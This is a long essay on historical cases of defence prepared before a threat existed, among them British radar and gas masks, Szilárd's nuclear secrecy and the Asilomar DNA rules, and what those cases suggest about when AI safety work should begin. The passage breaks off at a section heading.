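# Defences built years before the threat: precedents and what they suggest about timing AI safety work

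## What counts as preparing for a threat before it exists

Anticipatory defence is work to protect against a danger before it can strike. Since the 1930s, governments, scientists and companies have tried it against air raids, atomic weapons, engineered microbes, a flaw in how computers stored dates, asteroids, germ weapons, pandemics and quantum computers. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, often turn to these cases because they disagree about how much useful work anyone can do on a system before it exists.

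Computer security has produced both a late defence and an early one. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program onto the internet. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm*, it hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours, and some institutions disconnected from the network for as long as a week. Users and administrators dealt with it through informal contacts. On 13 December the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to put technical experts, affected users and officials in touch with one another during similar incidents in future.

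Encryption meant to withstand a quantum computer is a defence built before the threat exists. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that would let a large enough quantum computer break the public-key encryption that protects banking, email and web traffic. The US standards agency, NIST (2024), published its first three finished replacement standards on 13 August 2024, after eight years of work. Some experts then expected a code-breaking quantum computer within a decade. None existed on 5 December 2026, when the security writer hrbrmstr (2026), in *Bonus Drop #135 (2026-12-05)*, tried to calm readers alarmed by headlines about broken encryption.

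DARPA had just seen an attack, whereas NIST's cryptographers had only Shor's mathematical discovery and no machine to test against. Even so, NIST was early only in a relative sense, because it opened its project more than twenty years after that discovery. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency was still pressing the owners and vendors of national security systems to start replacing the old methods, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026).

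### Terms for comparing the cases

Lead time is the number of years between the start of work on a defence and the moment the threat can do harm. The physicist Leó Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and the first nuclear weapon followed in 1945, a lead time of eleven years. Those dates come from *New report* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The end point can be harder to date. As hrbrmstr explains, someone might record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once there is a machine that can break the encryption, so for a secret that has to last thirty years the damage may already have begun.

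A trigger is the event, forecast, calculation or law that makes people start or speed up the work. The Morris worm was the trigger for the response team.

A threat-specific countermeasure works against one named danger. NIST's standards, for example, protect against quantum code-breaking but not against a stolen password. General capacity is the ability to respond quickly to many dangers, including ones nobody has named. The response team is an example, since its experts could work on any attack on the network. But general capacity can go years without a serious test. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) cautioned that none of the emergency teams founded after the worm had yet faced anything on the worm's scale.

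Feedback is evidence of whether a defence would work that is available before the threat arrives. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack against the mathematics beneath two major post-quantum standards (Sandle, 2026, *Q&A*). Cryptographers thus learned something about their defence although no code-breaking quantum computer existed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that the research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

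### The objection from 2013

In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to build the best case he could against MIRI's mission. MIRI later published their emails in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013). The question came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how anyone who knew so little about AI could act on the conclusion that it might be unfriendly to humans. His objection turned out to rest on timing. He thought AI was probably centuries away, and said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he gave significant weight to its arriving within a few decades.

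Muehlhauser wanted a version of the objection that holds even if AI is fairly likely to arrive in the second half of this century. In this version, people in 2013 could hardly know what to do about it, because it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" through narrowly targeted action, which might have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If so, mathematical research on how to make a future AI friendly, which was MIRI's speciality, looks like a poor bet, and improving decision-making institutions looks like a good one. The objection therefore applies to early countermeasures against a specific threat, but not to building general capacity.

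Sinick found support in a passage by the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that people extend a current trend to an extreme, hold everything else fixed, and recommend whatever would make sense if the extreme arrived all at once. By the time it arrives, other changes may have altered the right response, or the best course may have been to wait. Sinick, posting as JonahS (2013), described the project on the forum LessWrong in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, and a commenter called novalis offered an example from the late nineteenth century. For some thirty years, the major navies treated the ram as primary battleship armament. After one early success, it never again sank an enemy ironclad in wartime, though some ships rammed vessels of their own navy.

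The objection is at its hardest when several handicaps come together. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, by a group that researches the future of AI, lists six:

- the threat is unlike earlier problems;
- eminent scientists are not very worried;
- the prediction is complicated;
- the solution is useless for anything else;
- there is little feedback;
- work begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

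Critics had suggested that AI safety work has all six features, and that very few successful efforts do. AI Impacts pointed out that this could be because such efforts fail or because hardly anyone has made one, and only the first would justify pessimism. The group gives just four examples of its own, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three are Szilárd's work, and the fourth is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells.

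*Even if we can't lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, fairly states the positive case for waiting before arguing against it. Closer to the arrival of a technology, people know what form it takes, what would make it safer and whom they need to persuade. Someone could have changed nuclear weapons policy directly in the 1940s and 1950s, but hardly at all in the 1920s. 80,000 Hours replies that expertise, contacts and well-run institutions take decades to build, so a person in the 1920s could have started on those. This is a good reply, but it concedes most of the case for waiting, because it supports building general capacity early and gives no reason to build a countermeasure early.

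### The list of forecasters, and a warning about it

To test the claim against history, Sinick and Muehlhauser brainstormed cases of people who predicted something at least ten years ahead and acted on the prediction. The table lists the dated entries from *Can we know what to do about AI?*, with Sinick's verdicts from the emails.

| Year | Forecast or early action | Sinick's verdict |
|---|---|---|
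| 1896 | Svante Arrhenius predicts that human carbon emissions will warm the planet | Sound physics, wrong about how fast emissions would grow and whether warming would do harm |
| c. 1935 | Szilárd tries to keep his patent from Germany | The danger was obvious, so a weak test of foresight |
| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later, such as educating gifted children | Too hard to tie to the outcome |
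| 1960 | Norbert Wiener warns about artificial intelligence | Too vague to score; his related fears about automation and jobs look naive |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth*, on exponential growth and finite resources | A careful book that both critics and defenders had misrepresented |
| 1975 | WASH-1400, a study of nuclear reactor risks | Little relevance to AI |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | None: he read only the Wikipedia article and its references |
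| 1978 | China's one-child policy | Unclear whether it did good or harm |
| 1980 | The Ford Foundation sets up a think tank in India, which reportedly helped the country recover from its 1991 crisis | He could not find a source to check the story |

Arrhenius is a difficult precedent for anyone who favours early action. He correctly forecast warming, and climate scientists still use his equation for how temperature varies with carbon dioxide. But he wrongly expected warming to benefit humanity, so people who took him seriously in 1896 would have had a humanitarian reason to burn more coal.

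*The Limits to Growth* is a difficult case for a different reason. In June, Sinick declared the project doomed from the start because its authors were young, had thin credentials, and had apparently neglected people's ability to substitute one resource for another. About two weeks later, in July, he read the book, found a long discussion of substitution in chapter 4, and reversed himself. It is easy to judge historical cases too quickly. MIRI published its findings that September, after Sinick had investigated only a few cases, and drew no confident conclusions from them.

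Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, made the most important comment on the list. He wrote that many of the cases are known "because of their prescience or impact", so the ratio of successes to failures among them is almost meaningless, though systematic differences between the two could still be interesting. Sinick answered that "meaningless" was too strong and asked what selection effect Shulman was assuming.

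Shulman has the stronger argument. Two people brainstorming in 2013 are much less likely to think of a chemist who made a confident and false prediction in 1896 than one who was right. The list does include people famous for supposedly being wrong, so it selects for fame, which leaves out little-known successes as well as little-known failures. Successes are easily forgotten because a defence that works leaves no disaster to remember. British air defence, the repair of computers before 2000 and the other cases worth studying in detail were all selected in the same way, so nobody can estimate a success rate from them.

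These precedents can still be useful. MIRI went back to Szilárd, whom Sinick had set aside, and in 2015 released a 72-page study of him by Katja Grace. AI Impacts looked for further examples, but its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) found none as clear as his. Writing about the atomic bomb, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares such a history to a detailed account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can alert a reader to dangers and strategies but cannot serve as a map.

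### Four kinds of threat

If the differences between cases are the informative part, it matters which cases we compare. What a defender can know in advance depends heavily on the source of the danger.

Someone defending against a technology that nobody has built does not know when or whether it will arrive, or what it will look like. The 2013 objection concerns this kind of threat. Szilárd's secrecy and post-quantum cryptography are examples of preparing for one. The rules that biologists drew up at Asilomar for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) fit less well, because the technique already worked in 1975, although the feared organism did not yet exist.

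The year 2000 problem is the only case with a fixed date. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers knew exactly when the trouble would peak, but not how much would break.

Some preparations are for rare natural events, which could come next week or in several centuries. These include planetary defence and the vaccine platforms that scientists built before COVID-19, at least where the target is a natural outbreak. Unlike a new technology, an asteroid or natural pandemic doesn't depend on anyone inventing it, and competition doesn't make it arrive sooner. Scientists can also use past asteroid impacts to estimate how often to expect another. When Nick Beckstead proposed asteroid tracking for the 2013 list, he said it might be too statistical, and JonahS agreed that he wanted something more speculative.

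That is a good reason not to treat an asteroid as a stand-in for AI, but the case is still useful. Because the odds are roughly known, it shows whether people will pay for protection against something that will probably not happen in their lifetimes. Shulman, in the same discussion, put the cost of eliminating most of the expected losses from civilisation-wrecking asteroids at about $100 million. The defences are also technologies, even if the threats are not. Engineers have to build a deflecting spacecraft before they have an asteroid to deflect, and vaccine developers have to choose a production method before they have seen the virus.

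A hostile actor who adapts is harder to plan for, because the defence itself changes the threat. Britain's air defences and gas masks of the 1930s faced such an enemy, as did Project BioShield, the US programme to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and radiological attack. Sinick's notes on Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, in his emails with Muehlhauser, contain two warnings. The first is that an opponent who knows a defender's rules of thumb can act where those rules give no protection. The second is that governments often prepare for the wrong kind of terrorist attack, and had never considered the scenario of 11 September 2001. Quantum code-breaking partly belongs in this group, since whoever owns the machine will choose what to decrypt.

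### Three questions for every case

The first question is what made people start. Responding to a worm that has just disabled a tenth of the internet is very different from responding to a theorem. How long people waited after the first credible warning matters as much as when they started.

The next question is what they built, which may be a countermeasure against one danger, a general capacity, or some of each. The answer should also include any feedback they had while building it. If the 2013 objection is right, narrow work with little feedback will do worst.

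The last question is how the work held up when the threat came, changed or failed to come. This is the hardest to answer because it requires guessing what would have happened without the defence. When nothing bad happens, that alone doesn't show whether the defence worked or the danger was small all along. Britain's preparations against bombing are easier to judge than most because bombers did attack in the summer of 1940.

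## British air defence and gas masks before 1940

In a disarmament debate on 10 November 1932, former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He argued that bombers could reach any town within range of an aerodrome in the first five minutes of a war, and that the sky was too big to guard (transcript in Speakola, 1932).

Officials feared a "knock-out blow" more than a long bombing campaign. They expected an immediate, concentrated attack on London, perhaps without a declaration of war, according to *The Expected Attack*, the opening chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services. Germany had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles in the whole of the First World War. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planners, thought an enemy might drop 100 tons on London in the first day. By 1937 they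 expected 644 tons a day, with a possible 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours.

Baldwin never withdrew his claim, but he later qualified it. According to Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), he told MPs that some bombers would always get through, but that a strong enough defence might make an attacker wonder whether the attempt was worthwhile. Creating that doubt was a much easier goal than stopping every bomber.

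### From a death ray to a radar station

By about 1930, British planners had designed a chain of giant sound reflectors to give early warning of bombers on the south-eastern approaches to London. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the largest could detect an aircraft 30 to 40 kilometres away, which gave about four minutes' warning if it was flying at 500 km/h. The aircraft would have moved about 15 kilometres by the time its sound arrived.

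In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, looked into the ministry's work on air defence and found very little real science. He warned his director, H. E. Wimperis, that without some new scientific aid Britain was "likely to lose the war if it started within the next ten years". In response to this forecast, Wimperis set up a scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard within five months, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*.

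Wimperis hoped for a death ray, so the ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, head of the Radio Research Station at Slough, whether radio waves could melt metal or incapacitate a pilot. Watson-Watt gave the problem to his assistant Arnold Wilkins, who calculated that radio waves could do neither at a distance, but that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy to be detected at a useful range. The Tizard Committee heard this at its first meeting, on 28 January 1935, according to Purbeck Radar.

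Watson-Watt's memorandum of 12 February proposed sending out short radio pulses and timing the echoes. An echo from an aircraft 100 kilometres away would return in two-thirds of a millisecond. UKSSDC's *1935* points out that he was combining existing research on measuring the distance to electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere and on finding the direction of thunderstorms. The work moved quickly because scientists had already developed most of the technique for purposes unrelated to bombers.

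The ministry wanted a demonstration before it would pay. On 25 February Wilkins set up a receiver in a Northamptonshire field, and the next day a Heyford bomber flew through the beam of a BBC transmitter near Daventry. History of Information's *Robert Watson-Watt Invents Radar* gives the maximum detection range as eight miles. The test showed that aircraft reflect enough energy to detect, but it didn't test the timing of pulses because the BBC's beam was continuous. The result was enough for the ministry to release £10,000, and by 13 May four scientists were working at Orford Ness on the Suffolk coast, where they planned the coastal stations called Chain Home (Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*). The government stopped building the sound reflectors that year.

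In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether better defences had disproved his claim about the bomber. He replied that there had been "valuable progress", but that describing it would not be in the public interest (Hansard's *Air Defence*).

### Learning to intercept without radar

To stop a detected bomber, someone on the ground had to work out where it would be in several minutes' time and direct a fighter there by radio. In 1936 nobody knew whether that was possible, and Tizard proposed finding out before the radar was ready. Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* gives a detailed account of the resulting trials at Biggin Hill, an RAF station in Kent. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who organised the trials, and she wants him to have more of the credit, but her account of them doesn't depend on who deserves it.

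The trials began on 5 August 1936. At first the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height and from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Then the bombers began changing course at will, so the controllers had to keep recalculating, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937 the bombers could also change height and speed, but the controllers, still without radar, brought the fighters to within three miles in 85 per cent of twenty experiments.

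The trials gave Britain useful feedback more than three years before the attack. They exposed flaws in the direction-finding equipment that located the fighters, and gave pilots confidence that someone on the ground knew where they were and could bring them home. They also revealed problems that a laboratory might have missed. Controllers needed a way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and German and French broadcasting stations jammed the radio during every exercise.

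Radar then had to supply the positions that the exercises had assumed. Several stations might report the same raid in slightly different places, so staff in a filter room compared the reports, settled on a single track and passed it to an operations room, where others plotted it on a map. Regional group and local sector controllers used the plotted tracks to send up squadrons and guide them. The filter room began at Bawdsey, the radar research station in Suffolk. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, the RAF started moving it to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, where it took control on 8 November. Douglas and his colleagues also agreed to speed up the coastal chain, with a target of 1 April 1939.

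Britain added radar to an existing air defence organisation. It had created a London air defence command after the German raids of 1917, and in 1925 it founded the Observer Corps, whose volunteers tracked aircraft by sight and sound. Jordan, a historian of air power, argues that the RAF developed air defence throughout the interwar years and had the most effective system in the world by 1939. In his account, radar worked as a countermeasure because Britain already had a general capacity to use it.

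### What happened when the bombers came

The system passed its main test in the summer of 1940. Radar gave controllers time to launch Spitfires and Hurricanes against particular raids, so Fighter Command did not have to wear out its pilots on constant patrols. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* gives too little weight to everything else, including the fighters themselves, when it presents radar as decisive in Britain's victory. The exercises clearly mattered. According to one account that Campbell quotes, it is doubtful whether Fighter Command could have been adequately prepared without them.

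The Chain Home radar network had serious gaps. It could miss aircraft flying low over the sea, so the RAF had to build a second set of stations, Chain Home Low, to detect them. Chain Home's stations also faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps had to track raiders once they crossed the coast.

Night attacks were a bigger problem. In February 1936 the Tizard Committee had considered Watson-Watt's prediction that successful detection in fair weather would push the enemy into attacking at night or through cloud. His team began work on a radar set small enough for a fighter to carry. But in April 1937 there was still reluctance to attempt night interceptions, and Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, suggested only a limited number. The Germans switched to night raids in September 1940, and airborne radar did not become effective until 1941. Campbell criticises Dowding harshly for this,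 though she also says that the equipment was difficult to build. The prediction was correct and came four and a half years before the raids, but the defence was still not ready in time.

The system was useless against the V-2 rocket, because no fighter could catch it. The first V-2 struck on 8 September 1944, and the attacks ended in March 1945, when Allied troops occupied the launching sites. Titmuss counts 1,054 rocket incidents on land (in the chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*). V-2s killed about 2,700 people in England, according to *The Blitz*.

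So Baldwin was literally right. Bombers got through throughout the war, but they never delivered the knock-out blow.

### The forecasts of mass death

The most famous forecast of casualties multiplied tons of bombs by a fixed casualty rate. In 1924 the Air Staff assumed that each ton dropped on a crowded city would cause fifty casualties, a third of them fatal. It based this rate on German raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which involved only about 128 aeroplanes. The night raids had caused 52 casualties a ton and the two day raids 121. One of those day raids, on 13 June 1917, killed 162 people (*Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015)). Across the whole country and the whole war, the average was only sixteen casualties a ton.

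In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss traces how British officials used a multiplier of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure came from, but they kept applying it to each new estimate of tonnage. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed a sixty-day attack with 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured. Those 1.8 million casualties are exactly what the multiplier gives for 600 tons of bombs a day. After raids on Barcelona in March 1938, when 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72.

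Officials planned around these numbers. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, and in April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

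Titmuss's figures allow a direct comparison:

| | Pre-war forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |

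Some of the gap may be due to the preparations. A successful defence makes the danger look exaggerated, which is known as the preparedness paradox. Shelters and evacuation spread people out, and Titmuss found that the casualty rate in outer London boroughs was about a third of the rate in central ones. He attributes part of the gap to the government's protective measures and the lack of an attack at the outbreak of war, but he also blames uncritical use of old evidence, too little research on explosives and an inflated view of German air power. The Air Staff's 644 tons already included a deduction for British defences, so those defences can explain the lower tonnage only to the extent that they did better than the Air Staff expected.

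Like the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the planners overstated a danger, in their case the number of deaths from bombing. But they also underestimated how much housing each ton of bombs would damage. Bombing drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian it killed, and by June 1941 it had made about 2.25 million people homeless. The authorities had prepared a million burial forms, but the scale of homelessness surprised them.

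Better research on bombs came late and did not entirely solve the problem of forecasting their effects. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry, and an official publication of 1947 said the later raid had confirmed the forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came, with half the predicted number of bombs, and that the forecast hadn't mentioned homeless people.

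### Were the gas masks wasted?

People feared gas more than explosives, and the government prepared for it first. In April 1938, the Evening Post's *Gas-Mask Production* (1938) reported a stock of 30 million masks, with another half a million coming each week. Officials began handing them out during the Munich crisis. By 31 May 1939 the government had issued more than 46 million to local authorities, according to Hansard (1939). The National Archives' *War Gas* gives 38 million for September, apparently counting masks that had reached the public.

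The masks worked, within limits. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in *ARP* (1938) that nobody could live in a room full of pure phosgene, a lung-damaging gas, even in a mask, but that a good mask would protect its wearer in a concentration that could kill an unprotected man with one breath. Germany never dropped gas on Britain, so civilians never needed the masks.

Part of the case for calling this waste is that the government might have done other things instead. Titmuss says in *The Expected Attack* that officials knew far more about gas than about high explosive or incendiary bombs, because the government had refused to pay for research on those bombs. A Home Office witness later admitted that at the time of Munich the "main emphasis" of air raid precautions had been against gas. Fewer masks would not necessarily have meant more research on explosives. Still, the country had prepared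 best for gas, which it already understood, and gas was never used against it.

The other possibility is that the masks helped to deter gas attacks. The best evidence for this comes from the biologist Matthew Meselson, who wrote in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection* (1990) that in every case of gas warfare between 1918 and 1990, the victims were forces that initially lacked masks, as in Ethiopia and China. After the war Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators that his side had considered gas less useful than other munitions. Each side knew that the other's forces had good protection. Titmuss had no doubt that the Germans also knew of Britain's lead in civilian protection, which the newspapers had publicised.

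But Meselson's evidence is about soldiers, so it doesn't show that Germany spared British cities because their residents had masks. Air Force Magazine's *Gas* (2015) gives the usual alternative explanation, that Germany feared retaliation in kind. Meselson accepts that this fear played a part but considers it inadequate on its own. When Churchill threatened retaliation in 1942, he meant massive attacks on or near population centres. The historian Edward Spiers offers a third explanation, that neither side was ready to wage chemical war. In *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), Schmidt disputes this for the Allies, who he thinks would have used gas if the military situation had required it.

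The masks were probably a reasonable precaution, but the evidence that they deterred anyone is only circumstantial. Schmidt's research gives more support to the masks as a precaution than as a deterrent. In 1944 Churchill asked his planners whether gas would help against the flying bombs then hitting England, and they advised that it was unlikely to do better than high explosive. If they had recommended gas, Germany might have retaliated with it, and British civilians would have needed their masks.

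## Atomic secrecy in the 1930s and the Asilomar rules for recombinant DNA

In 1933 Szilárd, a Hungarian who had recently fled Germany for England, began worrying about a weapon that, unlike the bombers Britain was planning against, did not yet exist. He reasoned that if a neutron could make some atom release two neutrons, each of those could trigger another atom, and the reaction would keep doubling. Nobody had yet found an element that behaved this way.

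### A patent on an undiscovered reaction

Most of the physics in Szilárd's secret patent was wrong. The historian Alex Wellerstein goes through the text on his blog, Restricted Data. In Szilárd's main example, a carbon atom absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single neutron. A beryllium atom then absorbs that neutron and emits another pair. Each step triggers only one more, so the reaction never grows. Szilárd also suggested a version that would grow, but it would consume energy instead of releasing it.

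Wellerstein concludes that a sensible reader in 1934 could have dismissed all this. A commenter on the post objected that Ernest Rutherford had proposed bound neutrons in 1920, so Szilárd's guess was respectable physics. Perhaps it was, but Szilárd still had not identified an element that would make the reaction work.

It isn't clear what Szilárd wanted his patent to do. Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilárd hoped military scientists would scrutinise the idea and pay for experiments (interview with Katja Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). In her study for MIRI, Grace leaves open whether he wanted secrecy or attention, and finds that the patent achieved neither. Even with funding he might have got nowhere, because he planned to start with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table.

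In 1935 Szilárd also proposed that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* records his prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists were unreceptive. They correctly thought that his proposed chain reaction would not work, and they suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

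The five years of thinking did prepare him for the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. When the news reached him in New York in January 1939, he saw at once that this might be the reaction he had been looking for.

### The campaign of 1939

A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough neutrons. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

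On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He said only that he might send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and didn't mention secrecy. No cable arrived, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilárd then proposed a much better plan, in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

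The French refused. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his group needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also could not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia had proposed. A mistaken press release had led them to think that Americans had already announced the crucial result. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more credible.

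On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. George Thomson warned the British government. Weart judges that the secrecy campaign nearly succeeded and then failed disastrously. That seems too generous, because German scientists, as the French and Bohr rightly pointed out, already knew that fission mattered and could have counted the neutrons themselves. Complete agreement among the other countries would probably have delayed the Germans, but it is unclear for how long.

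### Censorship arrives in 1940

Szilárd kept trying. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he later persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. That spring Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element. The element was plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilárd talked Turner into delaying publication. But Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson hadn't seen the connection with fission, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed their paper showing the first step of the same process.

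Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had joined a publications committee at the National Research Council and was writing to journal editors to ask that they send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission without government help.

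Breit's plan was similar to Szilárd's, but the circumstances had changed. German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, told Breit he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit also had an official position, which Szilárd had lacked. Wellerstein thinks the secrecy campaign was Szilárd's most important contribution, because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. The army later absorbed that system into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb.

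### Did hiding the graphite result slow Germany?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it was very low. Szilárd wanted the result kept secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the group, asked him not to publish.

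Weart argues that this might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists later concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. For years historians blamed the physicist Walther Bothe, who made the German measurement in January 1941, and Bruce Cameron Reed still did in *Piles of piles* (2020).

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked Bothe's work with a modern simulation. His graphite, the purest that Germany made in quantity, contained about seven boron atoms per million. Boron absorbs neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so even this trace more than doubled the graphite's absorption:

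| Material | Neutron absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon, modern value | 3.15 |
| Bothe's graphite, as he measured it | 9.2 |
| Bothe's graphite, corrected | 7.7 |
| Carbon, as Fermi measured it in April 1940 | 3.0 |

A millibarn measures the size of the target that an atom presents to a neutron. Bothe's figure was too high mainly because he used an inaccurate value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and Fermi used the same value. Bothe also burned some graphite to measure the impurities left in the ash. He didn't realise that boron escapes during burning, so he attributed boron's neutron absorption to carbon. Fermi had run into the same puzzle about two weeks earlier. Szilárd correctly suspected that boron was escaping as vapour, but a physicist at the graphite manufacturer dismissed the idea.

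The German chronology is the strongest evidence against Weart's claim. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the boron but still rejected graphite because it considered a purer product practically impossible to make. Publishing Fermi's figure might have led German physicists to look for boron sooner, but it couldn't have given them purer graphite. The Americans solved the problem with unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime production priority. Germany's main graphite maker had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, before Fermi took his measurement. Fermi's figure was probably too low by mistake, since he had used ordinary commercial graphite.

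Reed has since changed his mind. In 2026 he and two co-authors called Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct" (Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*). They also argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project cost an estimated 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. The historian Mark Walker disagrees with them about how hard the German scientists tried, but he too describes a small project. He says the army concluded in late 1941 that the research could not affect the outcome of the war, and handed it to a civilian agency.

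German physicists learned from McMillan and Abelson's paper about the element that would become plutonium, arguably a more valuable clue than the carbon figure, but Popp and colleagues find that the paper had no effect on the German project's work. If Germany made no use of that clue, Szilárd's success in keeping the carbon figure secret probably made little difference. MIRI similarly concludes that his efforts probably slowed Germany in expectation but may not have mattered much. Secrecy also had a drawback for the Allies. French scientists who escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and the British followed them. Fermi's result might have pointed the British towards graphite instead.

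### The biologists stop work

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s remembered the physicists' part in the atomic bomb. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and stopped.

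In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him speak asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance they didn't already have, and the other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

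About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. Until the end, the organisers expected no consensus, but the scientists voted overwhelmingly to let recombinant DNA research resume under safety rules. Three prominent scientists, including James Watson, voted against. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, gives some of the credit for the agreement to Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak. He frightened the audience the evening before the vote by explaining who might be liable if the research hurt someone.

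### Matching the containment to the danger

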